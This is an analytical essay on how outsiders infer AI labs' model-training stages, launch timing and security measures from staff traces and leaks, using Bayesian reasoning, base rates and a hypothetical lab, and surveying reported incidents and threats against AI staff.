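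Outsiders may also hear about a move late. Fletcher and Khan date one original xAI employee's return to OpenAI to May 2024, and Fortune wrote about his departure on 28 June, at least four weeks later. A delay that long matters little for studying past events, but it could use up most of the warning time a rival hoped to get before a launch.

### Posts and interviews

A post has an exact date, but it may be unclear which stage of work it describes. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman mentioned that the company was training a model at one of its large data centres. Observers later concluded that he was probably talking about the model that became GPT-5.5 and that the work at this site was reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. Many people would take "training" to mean pretraining and so think the model was a stage further from release than it was.

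Employees may also know less than outsiders imagine. Buck and Anders note that, because of compartmentalisation, even people inside a lab don't see everything it knows. The best example is the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched. Others did know and bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Outsiders watching the staff for signs of an important launch would have been watching people who did not know about it or did not expect much from it.

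Some posts contain nothing new. For example, an xAI employee mentioned the unreleased Grok 3, but the company had already acknowledged that the model existed, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced* (2025).

Interviews are longer and harder to control. In January 2026 an xAI engineer spoke for 71 minutes on the podcast *Relentless*. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports him saying that the leases for the company's data centre land were technically temporary because this was the fastest way to get permits and start building, though he assumed they would become permanent. He also said that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's core production APIs, the software through which other programs use its models. The Information used the interview for an article about xAI's plans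 to automate white-collar work.

All of this came from someone in a position to know, but very little of it helps to date a model. The temporary leases show that xAI put speed first, but not when a training run would start there. The emphasis on speed was already public, since the company was proud of having built one data centre in 122 days. A rebuild of production software might come before a launch, but companies also rebuild software because the old version is slow or unreliable. The plans for white-collar work were a poor guide to what came next, because xAI reportedly paused the project within about two months.

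The engineer left xAI within days of the podcast, and many people immediately assumed that the company had dismissed him for being too candid. Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk* says it is unclear whether the two events were connected. Neither the company nor Musk commented, and the engineer did not respond to questions. He had been praising xAI and recruiting for his team shortly before, which makes a resignation planned for months less likely but does not show who ended the job or why. A co-founder left about a day after him because of an illness, and there is no known link between the two exits, although they would have looked like a pattern without that explanation.

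### Credits and the quiet before a launch

Labs name authors and testers in their papers and *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. A system card normally appears with its model, so its credits come too late to predict that launch. But outsiders can learn from the credits who tested the last model, and some of the same people may test the next one.

Reworr's study of OpenAI's red team (its safety testers) is the only direct test of a timing trace. The idea was that testers would post less in the weeks before a launch because testing kept them busy. Reworr took the names from system cards and compared the testers' Twitter activity with known release dates. The dip was too slight to rely on, partly because the study covered only about 30 accounts and partly because Twitter's restrictions limited how much of each person's history was available. Nobody appears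 to have published a replication since.

A hypothetical example shows why a small dip in posting means so little. Suppose 30 people each post five times a week on average, for a total of 150 posts. If the posts are independent, the weekly total typically varies by about 12 posts through chance (one standard deviation, the square root of 150). If testing a new model cut posting by 10%, the total would fall by 15 posts, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a dip at least that large in about six weeks of every year.

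Combining data from several launches helps to establish whether testers post less before a launch. Over the three weeks before each of four launches, the group would normally write 1,800 posts in total, with a standard deviation of about 42. A 10% dip, or 180 posts, is therefore more than four standard deviations and hard to attribute to chance. But this wouldn't help an outsider much with predicting the next launch, because he has only the last three weeks of posts to go on, and over three weeks the same 10% dip is only about two standard deviations. He will also be checking repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely.

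Real posting is also burstier than this calculation assumes, because people write threads, get into arguments and then say nothing for a week. If the 150 posts came in 30 threads of five, the standard deviation for one week would be about 27 posts, and the 10% dip would be only about half of that. Holidays and large conferences are a bigger problem because they quieten many accounts at the same time. Reworr suggested including more employees, which would reduce the random noise but would not remove these shared dips.

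The signal may also be weaker than it looks because someone who tested one model may not test the next, and people who aren't testing have no reason to post less. Including them makes any dip in posting smaller. Staff whose job involves publicity may even post more as a launch approaches.

Reworr also proposed looking at other companies and indicators, and combining several weak signals, though it is unclear how much separate evidence those signals would provide. A commenter on the post hoped that similar methods could date pretraining or the end of a model's training data. That looks harder. Pretraining a large model can last for months, and if staff are busy and post less for that long, the lower level starts to look normal. The end of the training data is a choice about which documents to include, and may not change anyone's working week.

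### What leaks added in March 2026

In March 2026, outsiders learned that two labs had completed major stages of training. The discoveries came within days of each other, and neither relied on staff traces. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. The software behind its website made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private, and the company blamed human error. One of the files was a draft announcement subtitled "We have finished training a new AI model: Claude Mythos", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

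The Indian Express noted that this came days after news that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. The Information first reported that news in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The Decoder reported that the story was based on an internal memo in which Altman told employees to expect a "very strong model" in "a few weeks".

Both leaks named a stage outright, which no trace in this section does, but they could still be misread. The Anthropic draft had two versions, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara, so a hasty reader could have counted two models. The draft described training as complete, but a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that the company was still "developing" the model and testing it with a few customers. Both statements can be true,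 since labs keep adjusting a model while they test it.

The leak also came later than it seemed, because Anthropic's employees had been able to use an early version of Mythos since 24 February, a month before the draft came to light. Anthropic announced the model about two weeks after the leak, but Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that only selected companies could use it, so the leak did not point to a normal launch. Anthropic explained in the system card that it had decided against general availability because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Some outsiders had wondered whether Spud would be as large a step as Mythos. Spud did become a public model, GPT-5.5, but it was a smaller step.

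One of the exposed files was an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Outsiders need facts like this to explain why an account has gone quiet, but they can normally learn such a fact only if the employee chooses to mention it or somebody reveals it by mistake.

Staff can cause such leaks themselves. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a digital key along with some computer code, and KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private models. The code was a staff trace, but the names of unreleased models came from the leaked key. Some of the names contained what look like dates from autumn 2024, which could mark when training started or ended, or when somebody saved a copy. Several of the models seem to have been made for internal work at Musk's companies, so their dates would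 not have indicated anything about a public release.

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from the product than from the people who make it. Axios reported speculation on 18 August 2026 that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some users' accounts. The guess was right, as Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two weeks later, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. The same article mentions a theory that Anthropic had already trained a second Mythos model and was using it to train a third. That theory is much harder for outsiders to check because no customer would have seen either model.

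Someone who has correctly identified the current stage still has to guess how long the next one will take, and past models may be a poor guide. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had introduced extra safety requirements that could slow future releases, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic said it may hold models back even when this costs it money. It also delayed pretraining for security reasons, so an outsider who knew that the staff, chips and data were in place could still have got the starting date wrong.

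## How reliable are conclusions drawn from such traces?

A staff trace hardly ever proves when a lab will release a model. It makes some dates more likely than others, and how much more depends on how often the same trace turns up when no release is coming. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

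The prior odds are the odds before the reader sees the trace. They should come from the *base rate*, which is how often something is true across similar cases. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the trace is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A trace with a ratio of 1 is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't help the reader decide between them.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes research on the theorem that the CIA sponsored while he was an analyst there. In his example, foreign troops move to a border. An analyst who thinks this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not should double the odds of war. The analysts in the trial supplied only such ratios and a machine kept track of the odds, because some psychologists had found that people are better at judging a single piece of evidence than at summing up a large body of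 it.

### Three traces and a possible June launch

Suppose it is early May and a reader wants to know whether Larkmere will release a model within six weeks. Its past launches came at irregular intervals, and a launch followed within six weeks on 20% of the days in its history. This gives prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The reader then finds three traces.

| Trace | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
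|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Larkmere advertises for a launch manager | 1.3 | 0.325 | 25% |
| A research lead drops out of a June conference | 2 | 0.65 | 39% |
| A newsletter says Larkmere's researchers are clearing their calendars | 1.5 | 0.975 | 49% |

The advertisement has a low ratio because a growing company needs launch managers for many kinds of products. If such an advertisement is online 65% of the time before a model launch and 50% of the time otherwise, the ratio is 65/50, or 1.3.

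Together, the three traces raise the probability of a launch to 49%, which is more than double the starting figure but still slightly below even odds. This figure is correct only if the traces are independent. If the newsletter's author had relied only on the change in the conference programme, the third trace would add nothing to the second, so its ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 39%. If the author saw the programme and also asked a friend at Larkmere, the probability would be somewhere between 39% and 49%.

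The ratios are guesses. Someone who rated the same three traces at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1 would get 27%, and someone who chose 2, 3 and 2 would get 75%. Critics of the CIA research made a similar complaint, that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. According to Zlotnick, the method's supporters replied that analysts who use words disagree just as much, but less visibly. That seems to me a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. Another CIA paper, *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, applied the method to three problems and reports that the results on the Middle East, the most complex of them, were the least satisfying.

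### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose somebody relies on a single alarm that goes off when Larkmere's testers post unusually little. Larkmere launches a model in 10% of three-week periods. The alarm goes off in 70% of the periods with a launch and 20% of those without one, which would be much better than anything Reworr found for OpenAI's testers.

Out of 100 periods, 10 contain a launch, and the alarm sounds in 7 of these. It also sounds in 18 of the 90 periods without a launch, so 7 of the 25 alarms, or 28%, are correct. Equivalently, prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 3.5 give odds of about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%.

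Many people would expect a figure closer to 70% because they neglect how rare launches are, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber those who have the disease.

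Axelsson, writing about software that detects computer break-ins, imagined a small site with a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from real attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, software that caught every attack could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless entries. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do, and the same is true of the Larkmere alarm. If it caught every launch, 36% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught only 70% of launches but raised half as many false alarms, 44% would be correct.

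The alarm is more useful when it stays quiet. Only 3 of the 75 quiet periods contain a launch, so a quiet alarm lowers the probability of a launch from 10% to 4%. That could be enough for a rival who only wants to avoid announcing something in the same week as Larkmere.

### How readers go wrong

Readers easily count the same evidence more than once. If ten accounts repeat the newsletter's claim about empty calendars, and a reader treats each as a new trace with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, his estimate will rise from 20% to 94% because of one newsletter. This repetition is fairly easy to spot when people copy each other's words, but double counting is harder to notice when several separate traces have the same cause. For example, a staff retreat in June would empty calendars, reduce posting and keep speakers away from conferences.

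Traces can also lose their value because of what the reader already knows. Zlotnick considers a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, the only plausible alternative to an invasion is extreme pressure just short of one, which would also involve moving troops. The ratio is therefore close to 1, although the troops will look like an obvious warning to anyone who studies the crisis later. Similarly, once outsiders know that Larkmere will launch something in June, an advertisement for a launch manager doesn't help them work out whether it is a new model or a new app.

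Evidence also becomes less reliable with time. Zlotnick points out that a government can reconsider a decision, so what it said in January is weaker evidence of its policy in February. A lab can similarly postpone a launch. An employee's honest hint in March that a model was coming "soon" should carry much less weight by June, especially if the lab hasn't released one.

Revelio Labs, which sells data drawn from professional profiles, warns that people can be slow to record a new job, especially after a layoff, and uses a statistical model to estimate figures for the most recent months. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) relies on these adjusted figures and explains that the firm checks them against the staff numbers in companies' regulatory filings. The corrections help researchers counting thousands of workers, but they can't show whether the Larkmere engineer who listed "post-training"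 in April had moved that week or in January. Three months is a large error for someone trying to date the end of pretraining.

People can also inflate their profiles. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, the study of retroactive edits that NDTV Profit reported on, found that people were much more likely to change employers around the time they edited a past job. If the same is true of edits to current jobs, a new line on an engineer's profile may reflect a job search more than a model's stage of development.

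Some hints are deliberate. In 1962 President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick imagines an analyst who mechanically applies Bayes' rule and raises the odds of missiles because such warnings are more likely if missiles are on their way. But Kennedy was trying to stop the Soviets from sending missiles, and his statements were a poor guide to what they had already decided. An executive who hints at a big June may likewise want to keep customers from signing with a rival, or to attract recruits. The hint's value as evidence depends on how often this executive drops hints when nothing follows. If that happens all the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.

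Conclusions are also unreliable when a reader checks many signals and keeps only those that fit. Suppose a reader looks back at Larkmere's last four launches and checks 40 signals, from job advertisements to the hours at which employees post, and that all 40 are useless, each as likely to rise as to fall before any launch. Each signal then has a 1 in 16 chance of rising before all four launches. On average, two or three of the 40 will do so, and there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The reader may honestly believe these signals predict launches, and if he publishes only those, nobody else can tell that they matched by chance.

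People also search selectively once they have a favourite theory. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that people are overconfident and fail to notice missing information. It also describes teams of analysts who settle on one hypothesis too early and then look for data that support it. A reader convinced that Larkmere will launch in June will notice the speaker who withdrew from the conference and may never count the eleven still on the programme.

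Finally, some readers treat silence as proof of something hidden. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested that a hidden group was waiting for the right moment. An essay on the Read the Sequences website argues that hidden saboteurs might well hold back for a while, but a lack of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. The lack of sabotage was therefore evidence against the group's existence, though perhaps only weak evidence.

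The same applies if nobody at Larkmere has mentioned a new model. Silence is certain if there is no new model and may be 90% likely if there is one, since most employees follow the rules. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the silence makes a new model very slightly less likely. The missing fission papers were stronger evidence because physicists who had been publishing regularly suddenly stopped.

### A test with an answer key

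Researchers can measure how often readers get things wrong by giving them a public record and comparing their answers with the truth. Al Ameen (2026) did this with sixteen synthetic firms in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a preprint from September. Each firm had private facts and 18 months of generated public documents, including job postings, filings and interviews. The test consisted of 128 questions that an adversary might want answered, about matters such as ownership, finances, hiring, technology and pending deals. Removing cases where the answer key gave no usable answer left 1,842 *cells*, each of which is one question about one firm.

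The test compared six systems. Two were versions of Al Ameen's own analyser, which extracts evidence from documents with fixed rules and, in one version, a small neural network. The other four were language models given a firm's entire public record along with the questions.

A simple score would be the share of questions a reader answers correctly. Al Ameen's main argument is that this score mixes up three things:

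accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The *leakage rate* is the share of an adversary's questions whose answers appear in the public record or follow from it. It depends only on the record. *Reading accuracy* is the share of those answerable questions that the reader gets right. Lucky guesses are correct answers to the remaining questions, measured as a share of all questions.

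Suppose Larkmere's public record contains the answers to 20 out of 100 questions, and a reader finds 15 of them. The leakage rate is 20% and the reading accuracy is 75%, so reading contributes 15 points to his score. If he also guesses at the other 80 questions and gets 25 right, he scores 40%. A more careful reader who finds the same 15 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 15%. Both readers know the same things about Larkmere, and the 25-point difference comes entirely from guessing.

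In the actual test, there were 56 questions out of 128 that no reader answered correctly for any of the sixteen firms. Nobody attempted 19 of these, such as how many months of cash a firm had left or when it planned to go public. Only one question got a correct answer for all sixteen firms. The figure of 56 probably overstates how many questions were unanswerable, because a better reader might have found something the six missed. It fell from 61 to 56 when Al Ameen added the latest of the six readers.

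Someone who always gave the most common answer to each question, without reading any of the evidence, would have got 479 of the 1,842 cells right. Al Ameen's combined analyser, which used evidence where available and otherwise gave the most common answer, got 512 right, only 33 more. Of its correct answers, 465 were guesses, 42 followed from specific evidence and 5 rested on a statistical association.

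Of the 465 correct guesses, 359 amounted to "no". Most firms are not about to be bought, for instance, and a firm never announces that nobody is buying it. People who make predictions about labs can build a good record in the same way. Someone who predicts every Monday that Larkmere will not release a model that week will nearly always be right.

One firm's chief financial officer says in a generated podcast that every growing company thinks about its balance sheet, and that he has nothing to announce. The firm was preparing to raise money, but an executive whose firm had no such plans could have said the same thing, so the interview couldn't show whether a raise was coming. The analyser wrongly defaulted to "no", the most common answer.

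The language models' guesses were harder to spot, because each answer had to be supported by an exact quotation and most of the quotations were genuine. Al Ameen then arranged a blind check of whether the quoted passages established the answers. Among correct answers with genuine quotations, the passage established the answer in 65% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and only 3% for Llama 3.1. This is a good reason to distrust a report on a lab, even if it has a quotation behind every claim, until somebody has checked that the claims follow from the quotations. The models did much better when Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated more of the facts. Gemini's share rose to 90%, so much of the problem came from asking about facts that weren't in the record.

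Al Ameen's test of rules of thumb is the most relevant result for readers of staff traces. Al Ameen wrote 42 business rules by hand, including one that a firm has frozen hiring if its job postings stop after a busy period. Only one of the 42 did well enough on separate test firms to be used for answering questions, and its answers were right 74% of the time. Another rule, that a low, even flow of postings means steady hiring, was right 73% of the time, against a base rate of 47%. Al Ameen let the program show it only as a weak guess, because it had not clearly beaten the standard guess for the firms it applied to.

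This may be too harsh on the rules. The simulator generated many of the test firms' characteristics independently of one another, so a rule that works in the real world could fail only because nobody had built the connection into the simulation. But the test still shows that many sensible-sounding rules can have no demonstrated value when checked. The rules people use to predict model launches sound about as sensible and have been tested less.

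The search for evidence also produced false matches. Al Ameen once looked for overlooked evidence behind the program's correct guesses and found 20 apparent cases, but 16 were spurious. In one of those 16, the word "growing" in an employee's review of the firm counted as evidence that the firm's main objective was growth.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to AI labs. The preprint is by one independent researcher, who developed the analyser while repeatedly reading the records of the same sixteen firms. The preprint gives no margins of error. None of the firms is an AI lab, and generated documents are more regular than what real employees write. Al Ameen's larger aim was to help organisations find and reword revealing passages in their own records, rather than to predict events. I would not use 56 out of 128 as an estimate for any real lab. The formula is more reliable, because it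 only separates correct answers a reader could have found in the record from those he could not.

Al Ameen also ran the analyser on a real company, Apple. The analyser answered 10 of the 128 questions, and at least two answers were plainly wrong, including one that named Apple as its own main competitor. Nobody could calculate an accuracy rate for the rest, because there is no answer key for a real company.

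### Dates that nobody can check

Outsiders who study labs have the same problem, because labs seldom publish when they started or finished pretraining. Launch dates are public, so anyone can eventually check a prediction about a release. Labs have disclosed some pretraining dates, such as when GPT-4's ended, but they choose which dates to disclose, and those runs may not be typical.

Most claims about when a lab is training a model are never shown to be right or wrong. A person who says in March that Larkmere has begun its next big training run will probably never find out whether he was right, and neither will his readers. Larkmere's staff could tell them, but confirming a correct guess would reveal what the lab wants to keep secret.

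Missing dates also make it hard to find the right likelihood ratios. To learn whether engineers change their job titles when pretraining ends, a researcher would need the end dates of many runs, and would have to compare title changes around those dates with title changes at other times. Without those dates, assigning a ratio of 2 to a wave of new titles is a guess.

Some people use the launch date as a substitute for the actual date pretraining ended. If Larkmere releases a model in October, they treat this as confirmation that pretraining finished in the spring. But if the gap between the end of pretraining and launch can be anything from two to seven months, an October launch fits an end date anywhere from March to August, so almost any guess will look reasonable.

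Vague claims are even harder to refute. If no model appears, the person who predicted it can say that the lab delayed it, cancelled it or kept it for internal use, all of which happen. They can also say that by "training" they meant post-training. These explanations may be true, but a claim that fits every outcome does not help anyone plan.

### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, forecasters would first register their predictions. Each prediction should include a date, a probability and a definition of "release" that settles whether a preview for a few selected customers counts. The forecasters should also list the signals they intend to use, so that they can't try many and keep only the best.

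Part of Al Ameen's study shows how much worse an analyser can perform on documents unlike those used to develop it. Al Ameen inserted 235 plainly stated facts into the synthetic firms' records and improved the analyser until it recovered 188 of them (80%). Al Ameen then froze the analyser and had another model rewrite the facts in different kinds of documents. The analyser gave no wrong answers, but it recovered only 38 of the 233 facts that passed an independent check (16%), because much of its earlier success came from fitting it to the way the first documents were written.

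Testing on past launches is quicker, but the tester already knows what happened. The CIA researchers considered replaying old crises and saw that they would have to keep hindsight out of their ratios. This problem is harder to control with language models. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) found that leading models could recall a well-known series of past stock market returns, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 between their answers and the real figures. A model that seems to predict an old launch from staff traces may be recalling the launch date instead.

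The second requirement is a comparison with a forecast based only on how often the lab has launched models before (its release cadence). Traces are worth the trouble only if they improve on that forecast. One common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a launch, 0 for none), where lower is better. In the Larkmere example, the reader's forecast is 49% and the cadence forecast is 20%. If a launch follows, the reader scores 0.26 and the cadence forecast 0.64. If none follows, the scores are 0.24 and 0.04. Over many such forecasts, the reader has the better average score only if launches follow more than about 35% of them.

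The cadence forecast used as a baseline should also be a good one. If Larkmere has launched a model every September for four years, a reader who predicts another September launch has not shown any skill at reading traces, even if he cites many job advertisements.

The third requirement is that forecasters report all their errors. For the alarm described earlier, those are the 3 launches it missed and the 18 false alarms.

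Even a well-designed test would take a long time to produce a clear result. If a signal caught 7 of 10 launches, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Larkmere launches a model every 30 weeks on average, so 10 launches would take almost six years. Zlotnick saw the same difficulty with surprise attacks, which are so rare that researchers have to follow many quiet situations to catch a few interesting ones. Combining data from five labs would cut the wait to a little over a year, but a signal that works at one lab may not work at another, and labs can change how they release models during the test.

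## What do staff traces reveal about a lab's security, and how have attackers used them?

Guesses about a lab's security are harder to check than those about a launch date, because a lab seldom announces that a defence has worked and may not notice when one has failed. But security work leaves many traces. A lab has to advertise for guards, investigators and engineers. Suppliers publish customer stories to win other customers. Security staff speak at events and describe their work on professional profiles because they may want another job later.

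| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for a security post | The lab wanted this work done when it wrote the text | Whether anyone took the job, and whether the control exists or works |
| Supplier's customer story or podcast | The lab bought a product and used it at least once | How often the product failed, and whether the lab still uses it |
| Talk by a member of the security team | How the speaker sees the team's work | Which parts are only plans |
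| Security employee's profile or post | The employee's own account of the role | Whether the account exaggerates or is out of date |
| Badge or branded clothing | Where the wearer works | What the wearer can reach inside |

### What an advertisement can show

A job ad for a security role describes a capability the lab intends to have. The lab may not fill the role, the person hired may spend a year on something else, and what they build may not work. It is also unclear whether an ad makes it more or less likely that the lab already has the capability.

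Suppose Larkmere is advertising for an engineer to work on a system that keeps model weights on isolated computers. It may already have the system and be replacing someone or expanding the team, or it may want to build one. If 30% of labs with such a system and 40% of labs without one are advertising for this kind of engineer at any given time, the likelihood ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A reader who started with even odds that Larkmere has the system should now put the probability at 43%, although many people would take the advertisement as a sign of strong security.

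If a job advertisement says an engineer will "maintain" a system, the system probably already exists, while "build from scratch" suggests that it doesn't. A lab can remove either clue by rewriting the advertisement.

People also tend to explain a job advertisement by whatever is in the news. In May 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator, who looks into threats from a company's own staff. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), a story about malicious emails to AI experts, mentioned the opening at the end as a sign that AI firms were paying attention. OpenAI later said that some of its employees had received such emails that month. However, companies usually need more than a few days to define, fund and advertise a post, and an insider-risk investigator mainly deals with people who already have access, whereas the emails came from outside. The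 attack may therefore not have prompted the advertisement, although a reader could easily conclude that it did.

### How outsiders learned about Anthropic's threat monitoring

Boguslaw's article on Anthropic shows how much a podcast and a job advertisement can reveal about a lab's security. From the podcast, he learned which supplier sends the company alerts, that the alerts cover protests, and that the security team uses them when executives travel. One speaker's job title showed that Anthropic has a global security operations centre. From the advertisement, he learned the name of an intelligence team, the salary for a new specialist ($180,000 to $230,000), and that the specialist would investigate particular people and events as well as general trends.

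One manager described a time when an alert had helped, so the monitoring existed and had been useful at least once. But he was talking to the supplier's chief executive, who had little reason to bring up alerts that came late or were wrong. A manager also spoke of making security "predictive", which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach that Anthropic is already implementing. The manager introduced the idea with the words "The goal would be", so he was describing an ambition, and Anthropic may have had anything from a slide presentation to a working system.

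Anthropic has a *person-of-interest process*, in which its security team tracks people whose behaviour worries it so that it can notice if they become more dangerous. The source is a spokesman's statement for a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article about threats to AI executives, not a staff trace. The spokesman added that the team had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to the police. This suggests that the process finds some of the right people. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the people it tracked never did anything, so outsiders can't tell how well the process separates dangerous people from angry ones.

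For the same article, reporters read online posts by a current and a former member of Anthropic's security staff. One wrote that his job in 2025 had been to protect the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the work soon extended to the founders, other top executives and their families. In October 2026 Anthropic published the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and it confirmed the post's account for at least two of the founders. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports from the filing that the board decided in 2025 that Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and their families needed enhanced protection. The company spent $2.75 million on his security that year and $1.29 million on hers.

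But a reader could have made a fair guess without the post. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, 38.1% of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Anthropic's spending is modest compared with Meta's, which was about $22.5 million for Mark Zuckerberg, excluding private aircraft. These sums pay for bodyguards, home security and drivers, so they don't help anyone judge how well a lab protects its model weights.

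Boguslaw mainly objects that Anthropic is watching people who protest lawfully and reporting others to the police before they have committed a crime. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the police about a Claude user who had written that he owned a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy, which made it hard for them to judge the threat for themselves. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor who has some sympathy with AI companies because they may be liable if they keep quiet and a crime follows. But he expects that as the companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who should not be police targets.

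Labs do face real threats. Lin describes a man who applied for a job at Anthropic under a false identity and allegedly threatened to harm employees' children. Lin also describes a customer who wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol to get a refund. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* says that in November a man in South Korea told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. This time Anthropic passed on the messages. South Korean police searched the man's flat and found no explosives, and he too said he had been joking.

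The monitoring firm Liferaft counted seven times as many online threats against AI chiefs and data centres in May 2026 as in late February. Liferaft's business is finding such threats, and the number fell somewhat in June, but a security team would find the increase hard to ignore. Several of the reported threats reached Anthropic directly, in chats with Claude or in a demand for money. They give Anthropic a good reason to read what people send it, but a weaker reason to follow public protests.

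### What insiders and official documents add

Insiders can explain how a control works in practice, which an advertisement almost never does. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on OpenAI's new security measures, drawing on people close to the company. McKay summarises the report in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. The company required fingerprint scans to enter certain areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

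An outsider might have inferred some of this from advertisements for access-control engineers, but would not have learned that some employees found the project rules almost impossible to work with, or that OpenAI later refined them. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the newspaper. Such details matter most for judging a control, because employees often find ways around a rule that stops them from working. They are also the most likely to depend on who is talking, since a person who resented the rule has more reason to mention it than a colleague who hardly noticed it.

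Labs sometimes disclose security measures on purpose. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that in 2025 Anthropic announced plans to search its offices for hidden recording devices, introduce several clearance levels and decide access to sensitive data by role. Because these were plans, the announcement was weak evidence at the time that the measures were in place. But Anthropic chose what to reveal, and news of the searches may discourage a spy without helping them get past one.

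Anthropic had already acknowledged that it delayed a model's pretraining for security reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* adds that, according to the company's share filing, the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Staff traces could hardly have revealed this, because a lab that hires security engineers before a training run posts the same job advertisements whether it waits for their work or starts without them.

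A company can face legal action if it misleads investors, so its filing deserves more trust than a supplier's podcast. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic said it had experienced threats to employees' safety and attempts to obtain confidential information. Anthropic also warned that people might seek jobs under false identities to get at its secrets and that outsiders might put pressure on employees. These warnings describe what could happen rather than what has happened, and lawyers have good reason to include as many such risks as they can think of.

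### When a trace endangers a person

Some traces reveal no secrets but still put employees at risk. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their office because a man formerly linked to the activist group Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in harming them. According to WIRED, the company also told them to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat and the measures were a precaution. Stop AI said it had expelled the man after he assaulted another member, and had warned the police and the labs about him.

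A logo on a jacket shows passers-by where the wearer works. That is enough for someone who wants to hurt an OpenAI employee and doesn't care which one, because the wearer is right in front of them. A profile that names the same employer is less dangerous in this respect because it doesn't show where its owner is at that moment.

The instruction was meant only for staff, but the public learned of it because someone let WIRED see the internal messages. Similar advice now seems to be common. A security professional told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary employees from wearing logos, particularly in unfamiliar areas. The advice is easy to follow, and it responds more to what could happen than to what has happened, since none of the threats Lin lists depended on recognising an ordinary employee in the street.

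Executives' workplaces are public knowledge, so the dangerous facts about them are their home addresses and schedules. Federal prosecutors say the man charged with attacking Sam Altman's home was carrying a list of names and addresses and a text that called for the murder of AI company heads and their investors. He denies the charges.

### Phishing aimed at AI staff

*Phishing* means sending messages meant to trick people into opening harmful software or handing over their passwords. Criminals often send them to anyone whose address they can find. A spy who wants a lab's secrets has to choose recipients more carefully, so he first needs to find out who works there.

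In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint saw an attack of this sort on fewer than ten people. All of them appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Proofpoint found this connection by searching open sources, so the attackers could have found their targets the same way. In the attackers' few earlier campaigns, almost all the recipients' addresses seem to have been publicly available.

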